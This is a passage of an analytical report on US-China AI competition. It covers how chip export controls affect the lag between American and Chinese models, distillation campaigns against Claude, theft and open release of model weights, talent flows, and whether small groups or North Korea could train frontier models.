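Current growth rates give similar answers. Emberson estimates in *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months* that the world's total AI computing capacity has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022. More recently, the compute of the chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year, according to Epoch AI, while the compute used in frontier training runs has grown about fivefold a year. The table combines each rate with a threefold yearly gain from better methods, the low end of the range Barnett cites.

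| What is growing | Hardware growth per year | Effective growth per year | Delay from a tenfold shortage | Added by each doubling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chips sold each quarter | 2.5 times | 7.5 times | 14 months | 4 months |
| All AI chips in use | 3.3 times | 10 times | 12 months | 3.6 months |
| Largest training runs | 5 times | 15 times | 10 months | 3 months |

The faster methods improve, the shorter the delay a chip shortage causes. If methods improved 60-fold a year, the high end of Barnett's range, a tenfold shortage would cause a delay of only about five months.

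At twelvefold annual growth, America's seven-to-one lead over China in compute implies that Chinese models trail by nine or ten months. Counting rented chips as Chinese reduces this to about seven months, which is the average lag Epoch AI measured. The match lends the theory some support but could easily be a coincidence.

The strict controls that Rhodium Group modelled would double the compute gap in 2027, which on this arithmetic adds a little over three months to the delay. The group's scenarios for 2030 imply delays from about five months, under the loosest policy with strong Chinese chip production, to about 14 months, under the strictest policy with weak production, a difference of around nine months. If progress slowed, the same ratios would mean longer delays.

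The calculation assumes that both countries use equally good methods, that their compute grows at the same rate, and that they devote the same share of it to training. It also treats each country as one developer, although American compute is divided among several competing companies and much of it is used to answer users' queries. And it measures only how late a model arrives. If two countries had equally good models, the one with seven times the compute could run about seven times as many copies.

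Individual training runs don't fit the theory well. Epoch AI estimates that Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking took 4.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train, about 1/120 as much as Grok 4. At twelvefold growth a year, that shortage should mean a delay of nearly two years. But K2 Thinking came out in November 2025 with about the same score as OpenAI's o4-mini, which was seven months old. American models also vary widely in how much compute they need for a given score. GPT-5 scored higher than Grok 4 with about an eighth of the training compute, although Epoch AI labels both compute figures speculative. A developer can make up for a small final run by doing better experiments beforehand or by learning from a stronger model.

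### Who gains from better algorithms

A better method that cuts the compute needed for a given ability helps the country with fewer chips, but it also helps the country with more, as Konstantin Pilz, Lennart Heim and Nicholas Brown explain in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023). They describe an "access effect", in which more developers can reach a given ability, and a "performance effect", in which every developer can do more with the compute it already has.

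Suppose an American developer has 1,000 units of compute and a Chinese one has 100, and both adopt a new method that makes each unit go ten times as far. The Chinese developer can now build the model that previously took 1,000 units, which the American developer could already build. But the American developer now has the equivalent of 10,000 units, still ten times as much as the Chinese one, and can build a better model.

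Some methods of making training more efficient may help developers with many chips more than those with few. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach et al., 2025) found that most of the efficiency gains it could account for between 2012 and 2023 came from a change in network design. The benefit of that change grows with the size of the training run, and larger runs need more chips.

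The performance effect matters more if the controls are meant to keep the leader ahead, because it preserves much of the leader's advantage. The access effect matters more if they are meant to stop a rival from reaching a fixed level of capability, such as the ability to help design a pathogen, because the rival will eventually reach that level however far ahead the leader is by then.

A shortage also gives developers a reason to use chips more efficiently. CAISI compared V4 Pro with GPT-5.4 mini, the American model closest to it in price and ability, and found V4 Pro cheaper on five of seven tests. But American developers can adopt any method a Chinese company publishes and use it on far more chips.

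### Chips, money, talent and copying

Several Chinese developers say they lack compute. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, told the Chinese outlet 36Kr in July 2024 that money had never been a problem for his company, but the embargo on advanced chips was. DeepSeek's technical report on its V3.2 model, from December 2025, attributes the model's narrower knowledge of the world to less training compute. In January 2026 Justin Lin, who then led Alibaba's Qwen models, said that OpenAI could put enormous compute into research while his own team used most of its supply to serve customers. He gave a Chinese company less than a 20% chance of overtaking the leading American ones within three to five years.

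These companies may find it convenient to blame chips, but admitting a weakness also hurts their standing with customers and investors, so I would give their statements some weight.

In the same interview, Liang also blamed less efficient methods and data. He estimated that because of them, the best Chinese developers needed about four times as much compute as the best foreign ones to get the same result. At twelvefold growth a year, that would put them nearly seven months behind, enough to explain the whole average lag without any shortage of chips. The estimate is rough and more than two years old, and the two causes overlap, since a developer with few chips can run fewer of the experiments that lead to better methods.

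Money is another constraint. Epoch AI found that China's six leading AI firms earn about 10% as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic combined. According to Caixin Global, private investment in American AI was $285.9 billion in 2025, 23 times the Chinese figure, though Chinese state funds make up some of the difference. Without export controls, Chinese companies would have bought more American chips, but probably not as many as their American rivals.

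The United States has not restricted France's access to chips in the way it has China's. Yet Mistral Medium 3, a model from the leading French developer, scored about 135 on Epoch AI's index in May 2025, below the 139 that DeepSeek-R1 had scored that January. Being allowed to buy American chips is not enough to keep a country near the frontier.

Talent explains less. The AI Index credits China with 41 of the 100 most cited AI papers of 2024, up from 33 in 2021.

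Distillation from American models may hide part of the effect of the chip shortage. Mowshowitz thinks K3 is "somewhat distilled", and The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that this may explain its uneven abilities. If so, Chinese models would be further behind without American ones to learn from. Measuring the lag by release dates can also understate it, because American companies finish models before the public sees them, as scaling01 notes. Anthropic's staff, for example, had a version of Claude Mythos Preview six weeks before the company announced it.

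Epoch AI's series starts in 2023, after the first controls, so nobody can isolate their effect by comparing the lag before and after they began. The lag has not grown steadily as the rules tightened, since K3's lag of about five months is near the short end of the historical range. That counts against the simplest argument for denying China advanced chips, although Chinese companies could still rent them abroad until November 2026.

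The new rule makes a better test possible. Some Chinese developers rely heavily on data centres in Southeast Asia, which need licences by February 2027 to keep serving them, while others rely more on chips in China or the United States. If the first group's models fall further behind over the following year and the second group's do not, lost compute is the likely reason. Researchers would need to know how much compute each company lost and replaced, and to measure the models' ability with private tests. Records of experiments cancelled or postponed for lack of chips would be more direct evidence, but companies rarely publish them.

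### Whether a lead compounds

A seven-month lag would matter more if AI did much of AI research, because the country with the better models could then improve them faster. OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026) reports that in October its agents completed, unaided, an estimated 46% of the research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, compared with 23% in March. The agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but only 25% of those that involved writing code to serve models.

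AI models are better at completing tasks that a researcher assigns than at finding new ideas. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (October 2026), Epoch AI tested whether two models could invent a training method as good as a recent human one they had not seen. With thousands of dollars' worth of experiments, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%. Two newer models did better, but they had already seen the method. So AI is speeding up parts of research at the leading companies, but people still supply most of the important ideas.

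Even a large speed-up need not lengthen the lag. Suppose the pace of research doubles once models reach a certain level, and American developers get there seven months before Chinese ones. In those seven months the Americans make as much progress as they would have made in 14 months at the old pace. Then Chinese developers reach the same level and their pace doubles too. China stays seven months behind, but each of those months now contains twice as much progress. Mowshowitz similarly writes of K3 that the lag is shorter than before but "the months are denser now".

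The lag grows if the follower gets a smaller speed-up than the leader, and a shortage of chips could cause that. OpenAI's median researcher used $2,400 worth of AI a day at list prices. For a thousand researchers, that is $600 million over 250 working days, not counting the cost of experiments. If a shortage of compute limited Chinese research to 1.5 times its previous speed, instead of twice, the seven-month lag would grow to about ten months after a year.

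Progress at the American frontier seems to be speeding up. Claude Fable 5, released in June 2026, scored 160 on Epoch AI's index, and Fable 5.2 scored 174 five months later, a gain that had previously taken about a year. Larger models could have produced that jump without AI systems helping with the research. If Chinese models make the same gain a few months later, the American lead will have stayed about the same. If they take much longer, one of the likelier explanations will be a shortage of chips for running AI systems that do research and their experiments.

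## How trained models and methods spread across borders

A developer that is short of chips can still benefit from other developers' work in ways that export controls on chips don't cover. It can train its own model on a foreign model's answers, steal a model's weights, download published weights, or hire people who know how to build a better model.

### Distillation

To distil a strong model (the "teacher"), a developer sends it many questions. The developer then adjusts the weights of its own model (the "student") to give a higher probability to each successive word of the teacher's answers. Answers that include the teacher's step-by-step reasoning are especially useful, because the student also learns how to reach the answer.

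Training a model on a stronger model's solutions saves a lot of trial and error. Developers usually teach reasoning by having a model attempt problems repeatedly and rewarding its successes. A model that solves a hard problem once in 1,000 attempts needs about 1,000 attempts to produce one good solution to learn from, while a stronger model that solves it half the time needs about two.

In its January 2025 paper on R1, its first reasoning model, DeepSeek compared two ways of improving a small Alibaba model. The model scored 47% on a mathematics competition after large-scale trial and error, and 73% when it was instead trained on R1's answers. For the second method, DeepSeek used only about 800,000 examples to train this and several other small models.

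DeepSeek was copying its own model, which is normal practice. The dispute is about copying someone else's without permission. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) reported in February that DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax had made over 16 million exchanges with its Claude models through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. (An exchange is one request and the reply.) The counts in Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), published in September, are much larger:

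| Developer | Period in 2026 | Exchanges with Claude | Average per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | May to July | over 151 million | 1.6 million |
| Moonshot | May to July | over 23 million | 250,000 |
| DeepSeek | 14 days in July | over 12.1 million | 860,000 |
| Zhipu (Z.ai) | 17 days in June and July | over 3.4 million | 200,000 |
| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | over 400,000 | 20,000 |

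These add up to about 190 million exchanges, but not all of them became training data. Zhipu, for example, used most of its exchanges to clean up material it had already collected. Anthropic also accuses Moonshot and DeepSeek of secretly passing some of their customers' requests to Claude and saving the results for training.

In a joint advisory in September, the US agencies NSA, CISA and FBI (2026) named six Chinese developers and described distillation as the core of the developers' strategy. The agencies think the Chinese government probably knew about the distillation.

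Some details in the agencies' account are hard to reconcile. The agencies list GPT-5 among the models that DeepSeek distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and another model, V3. But R1 came out in January 2025 and GPT-5 that August. DeepSeek kept updating V3 through 2025, so the list may combine several campaigns. The agencies also say that Moonshot trained Kimi K3 on a significant amount of data from Claude Fable 5. Fable 5 came out in June 2026 and was off the market for twenty days, and K3 was out by late July, so Moonshot had at most a few weeks to collect the data and train on it. According to Anthropic, Moonshot mainly targeted the less capable Opus models.

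Researchers had already objected in July that the US government had shown no evidence that K3 was distilled, and some pointed to Moonshot's technical innovations (Shen, 2026, *AI experts blast US claims of 'IP theft' by Moonshot's Kimi K3*). China's commerce ministry called the agencies' claims groundless, said that developers everywhere, including American ones, use distillation, and threatened countermeasures if Washington acted against Chinese companies (Chen and Li, 2026, *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*). Alibaba did not respond when the Global Times asked about an earlier accusation in June (Chen and Zhang, 2026, *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance*).

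*China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models*, by SCSP, a Washington think tank that takes the threat seriously, warns that the counts are companies' allegations that nobody has independently verified. It adds that a narrowing gap between American and Chinese models doesn't prove that distillation narrowed it. By its approximate reading of Epoch AI's index, the gap grew from about 3 points in January 2025 to about 9 that November, when the alleged campaigns were already under way.

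### What distillation leaves out

Distillation does not replace the student model's own basic training. If each of Alibaba's 151 million exchanges contained 2,000 tokens, the word fragments that models process, they would total about 300 billion tokens. *Two Loops*, a paper by Luong (2026) for a congressional commission on China, reports that Alibaba trained Qwen3-Max on 36 trillion tokens, so the distilled text would be less than 1% of that amount. The developer still needs chips for a large training run, and more chips to serve the finished model to users.

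A distilled model also has trouble surpassing the model it was trained to imitate. DeepSeek concluded in the R1 paper that distillation is economical, but that moving beyond the current frontier may still require stronger base models and more large-scale trial and error. Developers must also be able to query a model to distil it. Anthropic saw no distillation attempts against Mythos Preview or Mythos 5, which it has not released to the general public.

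Withholding a model gives limited protection because other developers may reach similar abilities. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026), in a joint report with the House's China committee on 20 November, cites an American developer's finding that Zhipu's newest open-weight model could build complete cyberattack tools about as well as Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had judged too dangerous for general release five months earlier. Zhipu apparently did this without access to Mythos. Distillation, which trains a student model on a teacher model's outputs, does not carry over the teacher's safeguards. Anthropic's own research found that distilling general reasoning can help the student acquire dangerous abilities even if the copied exchanges contain little about those subjects.

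### Attempts to stop distillation

American developers look for groups of accounts with suspicious patterns and ban them. Anthropic now shows users a summary of Claude's reasoning instead of the full text, which makes the answers less useful for training, and it can demand proof of identity. These measures sometimes work. According to Anthropic, Zhipu gave up trying to copy Fable's hacking skills, but then switched to an older Claude model and another American company's best model because it considered their safeguards weaker. *Moonshot reportedly turns to Google and Meta models for distillation* (Constantin, 2026) describes a similar move after OpenAI and Anthropic shut Moonshot out. One company's protections therefore don't stop a rival from copying the best model that another company has left poorly protected.

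Uren (2026), in *America Won't Beat the Distillation Ecosystem*, doubts that Washington can do much about distillation. Chinese students, programmers and hobbyists also want American models, and a large grey market of resellers supplies them, often 70% to 90% below the official price. Some resellers sell records of their customers' conversations to AI developers. Uren thinks the export controls that took Fable off the market in June probably would have stopped its distillation, but only because nobody else could use the model either.

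Some access to American models is also legal. 台灣產經新聞網's *數萬假帳號發動「蒸餾攻擊」！OpenAI 與 Anthropic 齊防中企剽竊* (2026) cites a July Financial Times report that OpenAI and Google were serving Singapore subsidiaries of Alibaba, Baidu and Tencent. OpenAI replied that it bans access from inside China but allows some companies with Chinese ties to use its services from permitted countries.

The US government has so far mostly given advice. The three agencies recommended that companies share intelligence and subtly degrade the answers they give to suspected distillers. A bipartisan bill would have NIST, the federal standards agency, write guidance on distillation attacks, according to *Bipartisan bill would develop federal guidance for distillation attacks* (Johnson, 2026). The House Select Committee on the CCP wanted BIS to consider putting DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax on the Entity List, but by mid-October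 BIS had listed no Chinese developer for distillation, according to *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026). It is unclear whether a listing would help, since Zhipu has been on the list since January 2025 and Anthropic attributes to it a distillation campaign that took place eighteen months later.

The companies' defences against distillation may be having more effect. Zhipu missed its planned November 2026 release of GLM-5.5, its next flagship model, partly because these had improved, according to an anonymous source in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). The source said the new limits on renting chips could delay the model into 2027. If this is right, distillation had been making up for part of the chip shortage, and the two kinds of restriction work better together than either alone. But this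 is one person's account of one model, and Zhipu did release a smaller model that month.

### Theft of weights

A thief who copies a model's weights gets all of the model's abilities, including those the developer has disabled or not yet released. The thief can remove the safeguards with further training, and the developer can't revoke access to the copy. Copying a model the size of DeepSeek V4, about 1.6 terabytes, would take under four hours over an ordinary one-gigabit connection.

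The standard analysis of this threat is a 2024 report by the research institute RAND, *Securing AI Model Weights*. Sella Nevo and his colleagues found 38 ways to attack a developer and defined five security levels, based on the strongest attacker that a developer could probably stop:

| Level | Attacker | Rough resources |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | An amateur | One person, several days, $1,000 |
| 2 | A professional hacker | One person, several weeks, $10,000 |
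| 3 | A criminal gang or an insider | Ten people, several months, $1 million |
| 4 | A leading state's hackers in a standard operation | 100 people, a year, $10 million |
| 5 | The same state in a top-priority operation | 1,000 people, several years, $1 billion |

A $10 million operation would cost about 2% of what Epoch AI estimates xAI spent on Grok 4's training run. Nevo and colleagues thought that no developer could reach level 5 at the time and that any developer would need help from national security agencies to do so.

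Companies reveal little about their security, partly because details would help attackers. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, the company said it was well protected against criminals and most insiders, but its policy did not claim protection against a state that targeted it specifically. That is close to level 3. Anthropic also limited how fast data could leave the systems that hold its weights. If the limit were one megabyte per second, copying 1.6 terabytes would take more than 18 days, giving staff time to notice. In February 2025, Google DeepMind recommended level 4 for a future model that could fully automate AI research. In July 2025, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had restricted staff access to sensitive projects and kept more of its systems offline. These disclosures and reports do not establish how well any company would withstand a determined state in late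 2026.

The level definitions may also be out of date, because they measure attackers by their people and money, and AI now does much of a hacker's work. Anthropic reports that individuals and a state espionage operator each attacked many victims at once, in campaigns that would have needed many skilled people a year earlier. Defenders have the same tools, but they have to protect every route to the weights.

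Most known leaks of weights have not involved sophisticated hacking. In 2023 Meta gave its first Llama model to approved researchers, and within about a week someone had posted it online. In January 2024 an employee at a customer of the French company Mistral leaked a version of a Mistral model. According to the New York Times, a hacker who broke into OpenAI's internal messaging system in 2023 read discussions of its technology but did not reach the systems where the company builds its models.

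No company or government appears to have publicly confirmed the theft of a leading American developer's secret weights. This is only weak evidence that no theft has occurred, because an intelligence service that had stolen a model would keep the theft secret and could run the model on its own machines without the developer's knowledge.

Export controls do little to prevent the theft of model weights. The US control on weights would have required a licence to send them abroad, but thieves would have ignored that requirement. BIS never enforced the control and has now deleted it. Governments can do more by setting security standards for developers at home, testing their defences and warning them of attacks.

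### Open release

Many Chinese developers publish their models' weights for free. A government can't undo a release, because people download the files, alter them, rename them and build them into other products. Luong counted more than 100,000 models derived from Alibaba's Qwen on Hugging Face by March 2026.

Luong gives several reasons why Chinese developers publish their models' weights. Free models spread quickly, and the people who adopt them also improve them. Chinese customers are less willing to pay for software, so developers lose less revenue by giving it away. The Chinese government supports open models because it wants to spread AI throughout the economy and depend less on foreign technology. A chip shortage may be another reason, since a developer without enough chips to serve users worldwide can let others run its models on their own hardware. Luong leaves open whether China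 chose this strategy or had to adopt it. Leading American developers mostly keep their weights secret to protect their large investments.

The House committees, by contrast, call open release a deliberate strategy to make other countries dependent on China. They argue that state funds and subsidised computing power let Chinese developers offer prices that American companies struggle to match. They also see the terms of release changing, as some new licences require large commercial users to negotiate separate agreements and Beijing has reportedly considered restricting foreign access to its most advanced models. A company could keep using weights it had already downloaded but might not get the next version.

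A seven-month investigation by the House Homeland Security Committee and a partner committee found that Chinese models are already widely used in the American economy, although much of that use is hard to track. The committees looked closely at Airbnb, the delivery company DoorDash, and Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor. Airbnb's chief executive said in October 2025 that it was "relying a lot" on Qwen, according to the Washington Examiner's *House GOP launches investigation into Airbnb over use of Chinese AI models* (2026). Three companies are too few to show what share of American businesses use these models, but the committees plausibly explain their use by saying that they are cheap, easy to customise and nearly as good as the best. The committees found no American open-weight model that matched them on price and performance. In January 2026 Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 cost $1.20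 per million tokens and OpenAI's GPT-5.2 cost $4.81, though both had the same score on Artificial Analysis's index.

Open-weight models have benefits besides low prices and protection from a foreign shutdown. Rhodium Group points out that companies can run them on infrastructure they control, which lets them keep confidential data in-house. Outside researchers can also study these models directly, which they can't do with a model they reach only through its developer's servers.

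On security, the committees worry that a Chinese model may behave differently in ways that ordinary tests don't detect, for example when it writes code for sensitive systems. Anyone can also remove an open model's safeguards, which makes misuse easier for people who could never have built the model. The committees say this costs a few thousand dollars in compute for Zhipu's latest model. Replacing a Chinese model later could also be slow. The committees compare this with Huawei's telecoms equipment, which Congress had to set up a $5 billion programme to remove.

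Some of these risks depend on how a company uses the model. Moonshot and DeepSeek customers whose requests ended up at Anthropic were using a hosted service. A company that runs downloaded weights on its own servers avoids having its requests sent elsewhere, but still faces the risk of hidden behaviour in the model. A ban on using Chinese models in government systems would address both risks, but it would not stop hackers from using the models, and only Beijing can prevent Chinese developers from publishing more of them.

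### People and ideas

Ideas spread most easily when their inventors publish them. Google researchers published the transformer, the network design behind today's language models, in 2017. Ideas also spread from China to the United States. Luong credits DeepSeek with popularising large models that activate only the relevant part of their network for each word, a method that is now standard among leading developers.

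Secrecy slows the spread of methods, but often not by much. OpenAI released a preview of its first reasoning model, o1, in September 2024 without explaining how it had trained the model. DeepSeek released R1 four months later and published its method. OpenAI believes DeepSeek copied some of o1's reasoning, but even without copying, DeepSeek would have known which approach to pursue because o1 had shown that it worked.

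Unpublished methods mostly move with people. In December 2025 the Chinese company Tencent named Yao Shunyu, a former OpenAI researcher, its chief AI scientist. Moving to a competitor is legal, and California courts generally won't enforce contracts that forbid it, but taking confidential documents is a crime. In January 2026 a jury convicted a former Google engineer of economic espionage and trade secret theft. According to the House Select Committee on the CCP, he had taken more than 1,000 files on Google's AI supercomputing systems while secretly serving as chief technology officer of a start-up in China.

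Governments can slow this movement in several ways. The United States treats sharing controlled technology with a foreign citizen, even inside the country, as an export to that person's home country, although published research is exempt. It can also block foreign takeovers of American companies, and it restricts American investment in Chinese AI. China has reportedly discouraged leading AI researchers from visiting the United States, and press reports in 2025 said that some DeepSeek employees had to hand in their passports. In January 2026 China's commerce ministry said it would examine whether Meta's purchase of Manus, an AI company with Chinese founders that had moved to Singapore, complied with export control law.

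Broad restrictions on people would hurt the United States more than most countries. The research group MacroPolo found that in 2022 about 38% of the top AI researchers at American institutions had earned their first degree in China, slightly more than the share who had earned it in the United States. Driving them away would send their knowledge to China much faster than ordinary job changes do. China also doesn't depend on people returning from America. A Stanford study found that more than half of the researchers named on DeepSeek's papers had never studied or worked outside China.

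### Which channels reach the frontier

Distillation and open release usually spread abilities that are some months old. A distiller can start the day a new model appears. SCSP reports that MiniMax switched nearly half its traffic to a new Claude model within 24 hours. But the distiller then has to train and test its own model while the American developer works on a successor. Open-weight models also lag because their developers are behind the frontier, and anyone who downloads one starts with the same lag.

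A rival could gain the leader's full current ability at once, including that of unreleased models, only by stealing the weights. A single theft would erase a seven-month lag, but the lag would return as the leader built its next models, unless the rival could steal again or improve the stolen model just as quickly. The rival would also have fewer chips to run it on.

A rival that queries the leader's best public model gets nearly current ability, but only while it has access. Anthropic says Alibaba used Claude to help build its training systems and study new model designs, which could speed up Alibaba's own research even if it never trained on Claude's answers. Stolen or remembered methods take longer to help, because the rival still has to train a model with them. But they may apply to several later generations of models, while stolen weights soon go out of date.

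## Whether small groups and isolated states could build frontier AI

If one developer outside the rules can defeat a worldwide limit, it matters how many parties could be that developer. Discussions of "rogue actors" often treat non-state groups, isolated states and companies that move abroad alike, though their resources differ. A criminal gang or a network of volunteers has no territory and usually not much money. North Korea has territory, money and skilled hackers, but can't buy chips openly. A company that moves to a more permissive country has money and expertise, but has to leave its data centres behind.

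Small groups and isolated states may not need to build a frontier model. They can download or steal the weights of an existing one, or misuse one through an ordinary account. A gang that wants help with hacking will take the easiest route, and limits on training new models won't affect it. Public surveys so far show no surge in harm from such misuse. According to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, polls in June and September 2026 detected no increase in the share of American adults who had experienced a cyber incident, though such polls would miss most attacks on companies.

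### What a frontier model costs

Grok 4's training run cost about $490 million, the price of renting 200,000 H100s for seven weeks. According to Poleg's *Frontier training power draw*, the largest run to date drew more than 100 megawatts.

The final training run is a small part of the cost of developing a frontier model. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) estimates that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research compute in 2024, of which roughly 10% went to the final runs of models it released. The rest went to experiments, training data and unreleased models. Spending has risen a lot since then. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* puts Anthropic's computing costs at almost $10 billion for July to September 2026 alone.

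A group that no cloud company will serve has to own its chips. A typical one-gigawatt AI data centre costs $38 billion to build. Amazon's New Carlisle site costs about $50,000 for computing power equivalent to one Nvidia H100 chip. At that rate, a data centre equivalent to 200,000 H100s would cost $10 billion.

Staying some months behind the frontier costs much less than leading it. Denain and Wu found that the Chinese company MiniMax spent $141 million on research compute in the year to September 2025, and Z.ai spent $216 million in the year to June 2025. Followers can skip many experiments because the leaders have already shown what works, and can train on the outputs of the leaders' models. Many governments and some individuals could afford these amounts. But both companies mainly rented their computing power from commercial providers, which would be difficult for a group in hiding.

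### Falling costs and a moving frontier

The cost of training a model of a given ability falls every year. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) cites estimates that each year a dollar buys about 1.3 times as much computing and better algorithms cut the computing needed by a factor of three. Together these reduce the cost about fourfold a year. At that rate, a model that costs $100 million to train today would cost about $1.6 million in three years.

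The contribution of better methods is very uncertain. In a newsletter, Epoch AI gives a best guess of tenfold a year, with an 80% chance that the true figure is between twofold and 50-fold. The estimate covers better training data as well as better algorithms.

| Yearly gain from better methods | Yearly fall in cost, with cheaper hardware | Cost of a $100 million model after three years |
|---|---|---|
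| 2 times | 2.6 times | $5.7 million |
| 3 times | about 4 times | $1.6 million |
| 10 times | 13 times | $46,000 |

*Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, looks at the cheapest model to reach each level of ability. If costs fell 60-fold a year, matching a $100 million model would cost a few hundred dollars after three years. That is hard to believe, which is a good reason not to project the highest estimates far into the future.

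A small group may not get the full benefit of algorithmic progress, because some methods help large training runs more. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* reports experiments in which the transformer needed 6.3 times less compute than an older design at 10¹⁵ FLOP, but 26 times less at 3 × 10¹⁶. However, a small group can also train its model to imitate a larger one, a method called distillation. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97% of the larger model's abilities with 3% of the compute. So costs probably fall faster for a group that can learn from someone else's model than for one that works alone.

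A group with a fixed budget will fall further behind the frontier if the largest training runs keep growing fivefold a year. Suppose it spends $100 million on a training run now and the same amount in three years. Cheaper hardware will let it buy about 2.2 times as many operations for the second run, but the largest runs will be 125 times larger by then. The group's second model will be much better than its first, but better algorithms will help both sides, so the group will have fallen behind by a further factor of 57. According to *Today’s largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs* (Lee, 2025), GPT-4's training took 90 to 100 days, but by December 2025 one Microsoft data centre could do 23 runs of that size in a month.

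This growth could slow because training runs may stop getting longer around 2027. Longer runs have provided about a third of the growth since 2018, but Epoch AI calculates that runs of more than about nine months are not worthwhile. If growth slows, small groups will fall behind more slowly.

For now, a group that wants a capable model is better off downloading one. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reported in June that the best open-weight models had been about four months behind the best closed ones since January. If a group waited three years to train a model that costs $100 million today for $1.6 million, it could probably download a much better one for free by then. Cheap training becomes a serious problem for governments mainly if they have already stopped both frontier development and the release of strong models.

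Small models also improve quickly. Epoch AI found that a gaming card costing under $2,500 could run models that matched the best in the world from six to 12 months earlier. In July 2025, for example, a model with 32 billion weights from South Korea's LG scored 74% on a test of difficult science questions. OpenAI's o1 had scored 75% the previous December. Epoch AI's comparison ends in August 2025. Developers often tune small models for such tests, so the lag in ordinary use may be longer. *The Price of Progress* (2025) found that the price of running a model that reaches a given test score drops five- to tenfold a year.

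### Training over the internet

Volunteers or small companies could combine their chips over the internet instead of building a data centre. The main difficulty is communication. In ordinary training, every chip processes a batch of data, and the chips then share their changes to the weights before starting the next batch. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) calculates that over home connections, each exchange would take eight days for a model the size of DeepSeek's V3. The roughly 235,000 exchanges needed for training would take about 5,000 years.

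A method called DiLoCo avoids most of this traffic. Each site trains its own copy of the model for up to 500 steps before sharing the combined changes, and can round the numbers to send less data. The method wastes some computing. Going from one site to eight has the same effect on the model as cutting the compute by a third. If that trend continues, 10,000 sites would need about six times as much compute as a single data centre.

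By the end of 2025, the largest models trained over the internet had used between 6 × 10²² and 6 × 10²³ FLOP, about a thousandth of Grok 4's total. The compute used in the largest internet runs had been growing about 20-fold a year, compared with fivefold at the frontier. If both trends held, internet runs would match frontier runs in about five and a half years. In 2026 the company Macrocosmos announced *Orion-100B*, which splits a model with 100 billion weights among participants so that no machine has to hold all of it. Orion is not necessarily near the frontier, because the compute a run uses also depends on how much data the model processes.

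Epoch AI thinks frontier-scale training over the internet is technically feasible, but doubts that projects that train this way will find enough chips this decade. Folding@home, the largest volunteer computing project so far, simulated proteins. At its peak speed it could have done 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP in 100 days, about the size of GPT-4's training run but only 4% of Grok 4's. Bitcoin shows that an open network can attract much more hardware when it pays people to take part. Its equipment is worth around $30 billion, but is specialised and can't train AI models.

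A training network that anyone can join is hard to keep secret, but a government would struggle to stop it. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) points out that such projects have no central point of control. Large companies also train models across several data centres, but those sites are few, visible and under one owner.

### A hidden cluster of sixteen chips

The largest cluster that the draft treaty from Scher and colleagues would leave unregistered is 16 H100s. A group hiding that many would need about five years to perform 10²⁴ operations, the point at which the treaty would forbid a new model. This assumes that each chip runs at 40% of its peak 16-bit speed of 9.89 × 10¹⁴ operations a second, which gives the cluster about 6.3 × 10¹⁵ operations a second. At that rate, Grok 4's training run would take 2,500 years. Scher and colleagues' figure of two years for 10²⁴ operations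 fits 8-bit arithmetic, which is twice as fast, at 50% use.

Nobody would sensibly start a five-year run, because methods improve in the meantime. If the compute needed for a given ability falls by a factor of *g* each year, a group that waits *t* years and then starts will finish after *t* + 5/*g*ᵗ years. The table gives the wait that leads to the earliest finish:

| Yearly fall in compute needed | Best wait before starting | Length of run | Total |
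|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 5 years | 5 years |
| 3 times | 19 months | 11 months | 2.5 years |
| 10 times | 13 months | 5 months | 1.5 years |
| 60 times | 9 months | 3 months | 1 year |

By the same calculation, the 16 chips could produce a model as good as Grok 4 in about eight years if the compute needed fell threefold a year, and in about four years if it fell tenfold. It would take longer if the gains depend on large training runs. Both estimates also depend on researchers elsewhere continuing to publish better methods. Barnett thinks governments would need some restrictions on research to hold back AI for more than a few months.

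A richer group could link many hidden clusters. A hundred of them would contain 1,600 H100s, worth about $50 million, and could do 10²⁴ operations in 18 days if spreading out the chips caused no loss of efficiency. Based on the trend for training over the internet, the run would need about 2.5 times as much compute and take around six weeks. Better algorithms would make the same network more dangerous every year. Barnett suggests limiting the memory of unregistered clusters, or asking internet providers to look for the traffic from such training, though he warns that a skilled group might disguise it. The group would also have to acquire 1,600 chips and run a hundred sites without anyone revealing the operation.

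### North Korea as a test

The FBI blamed North Korea for the theft of about $6.3 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance in October 2026. At New Carlisle's cost per chip, that would pay for a data centre with 126,000 H100e, which could complete Grok 4's training run in about 11 weeks. North Korea would lose some of the money to laundering and would pay more for smuggled chips, but even at twice the price, it could afford 63,000 H100e.

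Buying that many chips would be much harder. The Moscow Times (2025) reports that North Korea has only three operating semiconductor plants, according to the South Korean authorities, and that Russia relies heavily on imports for advanced chips. Daily NK's *North Korea smuggles high-end computers and GPUs from China for hacking* (2026) describes a smuggling route for computers and graphics chips. But 126,000 H100e would be about a fifth of all the AI computing power smuggled into China by the end of 2025, on Epoch AI's median estimate. Chinese AI companies want the same chips, and a shipment of that size could probably get through only if Beijing tolerated it.

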